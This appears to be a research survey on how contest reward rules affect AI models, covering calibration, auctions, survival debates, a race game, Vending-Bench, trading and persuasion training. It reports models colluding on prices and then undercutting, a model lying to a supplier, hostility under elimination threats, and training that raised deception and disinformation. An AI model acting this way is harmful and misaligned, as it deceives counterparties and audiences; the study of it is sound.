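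The calibration error of 0.03 doesn't show how well the trained model could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that was right 62% of the time and stated 62% confidence on every question would have a calibration error of 0, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. Its average Brier loss would be about 0.24, compared with 0.21 for the trained model. Given one right and one wrong answer, the trained model gave the right one higher confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It had learned something about which answers were likely to be wrong, but much of the improvement came from no longer stating near-certainty every time.

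The training also didn't teach the model to decline to answer, so a user or a program would have to decide which answers to ignore. Damani and colleagues got the best calibration when they trained on mathematics and added a short warm-up with examples of reasoning about uncertainty, but accuracy on other subjects fell significantly.

### How much guessing comes from grading

Kalai and colleagues argue that models first learn to make things up in pretraining, when they learn to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the data contain no errors. They use grading to explain why further training doesn't remove the problem.

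Other parts of training may also contribute. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about grading, but adds that training on human preferences can reward confident answers whether or not they are correct. Changing the benchmarks wouldn't fix that. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* maintains that a model can, in principle, avoid false answers by declining when uncertain.

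The evidence on how developers respond to accuracy scores is mixed. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its caution gave it a lower accuracy score on SimpleQA than o4-mini. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 included a "net score" that deducts a point for each error. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that false answers have become much less common since the early models, although most popular benchmarks still don't penalise them.

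But a high rate of false answers doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model either. The website Live in the Future reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had the highest accuracy so far on the knowledge test AA-Omniscience, at 57%. When it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer nearly nine times out of ten instead of declining, so it got about 38% of all questions wrong. It would still score about 19 points out of 100 if each wrong answer lost one point, but about −57 if each lost three.

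Benchmark organisers therefore have to decide how heavily to penalise errors, and the right penalty depends on how the answer will be used. A wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than a wrong figure for how much weight a lift can carry. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the penalty so that models can adapt to it, but they concede that people rarely state one in ordinary requests. A model that declines to answer at the right times on a test with a stated penalty may still guess when a user asks a question without one.

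## Experiments and tournaments in which AI models are the contestants

A reward rule can affect a model through instructions that describe the prize or through training that rewarded the model for beating rivals. Most experiments use instructions. No published study appears to compare winner-take-all and proportional rewards using the same model and task, with everything else unchanged. The available evidence comes from experiments that varied other factors and from tournaments that kept their conditions fixed.

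### Bidding when the losers pay too

In *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) came closest to a direct test by running all-pay auctions with GPT-4 models. Three models competed in each auction. Each received its own random value for the prize, from $0 to $99, and made a secret bid. The instructions told the models to maximise long-run profit and explained that the highest bidder would win but everyone would pay their bids. After each round, the models saw all the bids and could revise their plans. Five runs of 15 rounds produced 225 bids.

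In equilibrium, a bidder with value v bids

2v³ / (3 × 99²)

In an all-pay auction, a bidder who values the prize at $50 should bid only $8.50, because it will probably lose and still have to pay. The same bidder should bid about $33 in a first-price auction, where only the winner pays.

The models probably bid above the equilibrium in the all-pay auction, as people usually do, but the evidence is indirect and the bids varied widely. Equilibrium bids average $33 in the first-price auction and $16.50 in the all-pay auction, yet the models' bids showed no statistically clear difference between the two (p = 0.26), and their first-price bids were above the equilibrium. About 95% of the all-pay bids were below the bidder's value, but that doesn't rule out overbidding, because the equilibrium bid is below the bidder's value too.

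In some auctions, models make different mistakes from people. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, and the best strategy is to bid what the prize is worth. Shah and colleagues found that 66% of the models' bids were too low, whereas 67% of people's bids in an earlier experiment were too high.

In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) reviewed experiments that compare models with people and found none on all-pay auctions or Tullock contests. Teo expects models to play well-known games close to the textbook solution because it is in their training data. Some evidence for this comes from the beauty contest, a winner-take-all game in which players pick a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to a set fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two-thirds, everyone picks 0 in equilibrium. Models choose closer to the equilibrium than people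 do, but this doesn't always win. If the average is 36, the target is 24, and a player who picks 0 will probably earn nothing.

### Telling models that only one can win

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma et al., 2025) compared ordinary debates between models with debates for survival. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) proposed answers over several rounds. In the survival version, they were told that the discussion was a zero-sum game with only one winner, and that the loser would get nothing and leave the platform. Another model rated the answers for boasting, inflammatory language, personal attacks and flattery, which are combined in the hostility score below.

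| Task | Quality, ordinary debate | Quality, one winner | Hostility, ordinary debate | Hostility, one winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts (accuracy) | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Open research questions (factuality) | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| Persuasive essays (factuality) | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 1.18 |

The models became more hostile and less accurate, especially on tasks without a single right answer. A neutral judge who commented on each round reduced the hostility. It also improved factuality on the two open-ended tasks, but accuracy on the fact-finding task fell to 0.10.

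These results don't isolate the effect of a single prize, because the instructions also threatened the loser with removal. A model might react the same way to a threat to remove anyone who scored below a fixed mark. Wording can matter a lot even without rivals. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) found that telling models to maximise their reward made them gamble more on a simulated slot machine. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), two different introductions to the same first-price auction led to average profits of 11.5% and 0.6% of the prize's value.

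*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) changes the pay rule while keeping the agents and tasks the same. An agent that wins a job receives either a flat fee or a payment that depends on the quality of its work. The flat fee gives agents less reason to invest in their skills. But both rules pay only the agent that wins the job, rather than dividing the pay among all the competitors.

### A race with a prize for the leader

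In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had models play companies in an AI development race. In each round, a company chooses safe development, which moves it 1 step forward, or unsafe development, which moves it 1.5 steps and earns it more right away. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. The leader wins 100, but the larger its share of unsafe choices, the more likely it is to lose all its earnings.

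Their game always gives the whole prize to the leader, or splits it if there is a tie. Suppose two companies develop safely for nine rounds, the average length of a race. They tie and earn 59 each, including the payments from each round. If one of them instead makes a single unsafe choice, it finishes half a step ahead and takes the entire prize. Even at the highest of the three risk levels, it has only a 10% chance of losing everything, so its expected earnings rise from 59 to about 99. If the prize were proportional to progress, the same choice would reduce its expected earnings to about 56.

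The seven models had no common strategy. Some made unsafe choices about equally often but reacted differently to their opponents or to being behind. Pham and colleagues also tested whether the models understood the game, and found that a model could recite the rules but lose track of the race or miscalculate its expected payoff. Giving a model the correct arithmetic could change its choices. An unsafe choice might therefore come from a calculation error rather than a willingness to take risks.

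### An experiment that would isolate the reward rule

Researchers could repeat Cason and colleagues' 2020 experiment with two copies of a model in place of each pair of students. The instructions would differ only in the sentence stating the reward rule, which would be winner-take-all, proportional sharing or a lottery. Researchers could then compare the results with both the equilibrium and the students' choices.

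Every version would need the same stated goal and answer format, with no threats. The researchers would first check that the model can calculate its payoff under each rule. They could then add a choice between a safe and a risky option, since a steep reward may change risk-taking more than effort.

Such an experiment would be cheap. Shah and colleagues ran more than 1,000 auctions for under $400. If average effort varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 20 points, about 250 pairs per rule would usually be enough to detect a 5-point difference.

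A model might also try to beat its rival even when the reward rule gives it no reason to. *neuralFOMO* (2025) tests for this by varying the gap between the model's points and a rival's. For example, a model could choose either 6 points for itself and 5 for its rival, or 5 for itself and 1 for its rival. A model that maximizes only its own points should take the 6, while one that maximizes its lead should take the 5.

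*Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* (2026) studied a live site that changed its rules twice within two days. The site made other updates at the same time, so the study can't isolate the effects of the rule changes the way a controlled experiment could. The study also checked whether the site's code applied the announced reward rule.

### How close models come to equilibrium play

Current models can play unfamiliar games well. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that invents two-player card games with betting, so that models can't have memorised the solutions. Twelve models, instructed to maximise expected chips, played more than 40,000 matches in 50 of these games. Each pair of models played every deal twice, swapping seats, so that neither gained an advantage from its seat.

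In the 27 games for which the researchers calculated exact equilibria, the strongest models did as well as equilibrium play, while weaker models lost to it.

However, a model that earns the equilibrium amount against equilibrium play may still be using a different, predictable strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock breaks even on average against an opponent who chooses at random, but loses every round once an opponent notices the pattern.

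*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tests models on matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose the first player wins 4 for matching on heads but 1 for matching on tails. In equilibrium, that player should still choose heads only half the time, since the opponent could exploit any other frequency. Several models instead responded to their own payoffs, as people do. Similar mistakes are likely in an all-pay auction with a known prize, because it also requires players to choose unpredictably.

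*Not Yet* (2026) reports that humans outperformed language models in a Colonel Blotto tournament. In this game, two players divide a fixed budget among several battlefields, and whoever allocates more to a battlefield wins it.

The *GENSTRAT* results also depend on how the organisers define winning. The main leaderboard ranks models by their average margin in chips. Ranking them by how often they won gave a somewhat different order, with a correlation of 0.77. The two rankings can differ because a model that wins 1 chip in each of nine deals and loses 20 in the tenth wins often but has a negative average margin. GPT-6 Astra led the main leaderboard with 0.72 chips per game to GPT-5.4's 0.64, but their error margins overlapped widely, so the top position was uncertain.

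Risk-taking can produce frequent small wins. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), the aggressive GPT-5.4 won 31% of the time against a mixture of models, while the more cautious Gemini won 8%. GPT-5.4's winnings averaged 130 against the mixture and 413 against copies of itself. A model that does well against one group of opponents may do worse against another.

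*GENSTRAT* doesn't test how a model's rank affects its play. Each match was a single deal and the models had no memory of earlier ones, so a model that was behind on the leaderboard had no information about its position and couldn't respond by taking more risks.

### Software errors that looked like strategy

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Pechon-Elkins and Chun corrected their own earlier study of 1,855 games between models. They had limited each answer to 1,024 tokens. Some models used up the limit on reasoning and returned an empty answer, which the software silently replaced with a fixed move. The study then counted these moves as the models' choices. The error invalidated the published profile of one model, Kimi K2, and affected every type of game. In a word-matching game, 35.7% of the recorded moves came from the software.

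The benchmark for good play was also wrong. In one game, each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and decides which claims to challenge. The original study gave an equilibrium bluffing rate of 34%, but calculated it from payoffs that differed from the game's. The corrected rate is two-thirds when the number is 3 or lower. A model that bluffed on a third of its low numbers would therefore have looked nearly optimal in the original study, even though it was bluffing at half the corrected rate.

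Fixing another error reversed a finding about the wording of the game's description. Describing the game differently left Claude Haiku's bluffing rate near 59% but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 8% to at least 65%.

Similar errors could easily create a false effect of winner-take-all rewards. If a high-stakes prompt makes a model reason for longer, it will hit a token limit more often, and the default moves that the software then supplies will look like a response to the prize. Researchers can check for this by reporting how many moves the software supplied. In *GENSTRAT*, it supplied at most 0.33% of any model's moves.

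### Price-fixing at the vending machines

Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs, gives a model $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine business. The score is the final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. According to TechFeed, the models know that their rivals are AI systems, but human pseudonyms hide which model is which.

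In a July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026).

Breaking the price-fixing agreement made sense even for a model that cared only about its own balance. If three sellers each sell 100 bottles at $2.15, each makes $65. If one undercuts the others by a cent and attracts all 300 sales, it makes $192. Agreeing to fix prices also makes more sense for a model pursuing money than for one pursuing rank, since higher prices that benefit every seller equally don't help anyone finish first. Price-fixing in this test is therefore weak evidence that winner-take-all rewards cause misconduct.

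Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that models behaved differently under the same rules: in an earlier Arena contest with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Claude Fable 5 initiated price collusion. Fable 5 also lied to a supplier about having a cheaper quote, a tactic that can raise profits with or without rivals.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the solo test's headline scores average five runs per model, which makes them more reliable than the result of one Arena round. Sol's $400 lead in one such round doesn't show that it is the better manager. Some news reports confused the two tests. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) described the three-way contest but gave Opus 5's solo score, $11,182, as the highest average balance. Opus 5 came second in the Arena round.

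### Trading and chess

In the Alpha Arena contest, the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives in October and November 2025. The stated goal was to maximise risk-adjusted returns, but the public followed a ranking by account value. Qwen3 Max came first with a gain of about 22%. DeepSeek's model gained about 5%, and the other four lost money.

One short run per model can't separate skill from luck. Suppose six traders have no skill, and each account typically rises or falls by 6% a day. Over 17 days, the best of the six would gain about 31% on average. Luck alone could therefore easily have produced the winner's result. A trader who borrowed more to take larger positions would have been more likely to finish either first or last.

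Kaggle's Game Arena opened in August 2025 with a chess knockout between eight language models. The models received the position as text and had to reply with a legal move, without help from a chess program. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by four games to none in the final. Knockouts are an unreliable way to find the best player, since even a model with a 70% chance of winning each match would win all three rounds only 34% of the time. Kaggle planned to base its lasting rankings on many games between every pair of models, which reduces the effect of luck. Neither contest tested whether models would have played differently for another prize.

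### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models on competitive success instead of just describing a contest to them. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each item, the model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members who chose between them.

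The training kept the version that the majority preferred and discarded the other. The reward was winner-take-all, because a win by 11 votes to 9 counted as much as a win by 20 to 0. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The table shows the results of that variant, in which GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Harmful content | Before training | After training |
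|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In the election task, populist rhetoric also rose, from 27% to 30% of messages for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama. Encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media rose from 1.6% to 1.9% for Qwen and from 1.0% to 1.4% for Llama. Some deceptions were small, such as a sales pitch that invented a silicone case and a post that raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

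The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was by combining results from different training methods and models. Its 6.3% gain in sales and 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing come from different training methods, and for elections it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation and populism. Its percentages for harm are relative increases, so the 14.0% rise is a change from 2.3% to 2.6% of pitches. If each figure is based on one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, that is about three more deceptive pitches, which could easily be chance. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose from roughly 17 messages to 49, which is much too large an increase to be chance.

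Success and deception didn't always increase together. Llama's social media posts won more often after training but contained less disinformation. With the simpler training method, Qwen's sales pitches became 57% more likely to misrepresent the product, yet they won only 50.1% of comparisons. Training on sales pitches may encourage exaggeration even when it doesn't help the model win. The main comparison is with untrained models, so training another copy on randomly chosen pitches would help show how much of the change comes from rewarding the winner.

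The success carried over to people. In a test of Llama's sales pitches, human participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result.

Deceptive or harmful strategies don't always help models win contests. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that bid against each other for work often deceived without encouragement. Explicit permission made them deceive more but didn't raise their win rates. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), a tournament between ten agents competing for points, the two agents in last place had followed a harmful strategy. That strategy earned less on average than the ethical alternative, and its earnings varied more from round to round.

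Researchers could compare reward rules in training by repeating the *Moloch's Bargain* experiment but weighting each version by its share of the votes. A pitch that won 11 to 9 would get a weight of 0.55 and its rival 0.45. A slight exaggeration that gained only a vote or two would then be rewarded less. The model might also learn less about what the audience liked, so a fair comparison would measure deception in models with the same win rate.

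Training can use relative rewards without being winner-take-all. In group relative policy optimization, a common form of reinforcement learning, a model answers the same question several times, and each answer's reward depends on how far its score is above or below the group's average. An answer that scores slightly below the best one receives almost as much reward.

Programs that play Go provide clearer evidence about winner-take-all training. DeepMind trained AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, to win by any margin. When AlphaGo was ahead, it often gave up points to make its victory safer, as contest theory predicts for a leader. KataGo, a later program, also gives some weight to the score, partly so that it keeps playing for points once the winner is clear.
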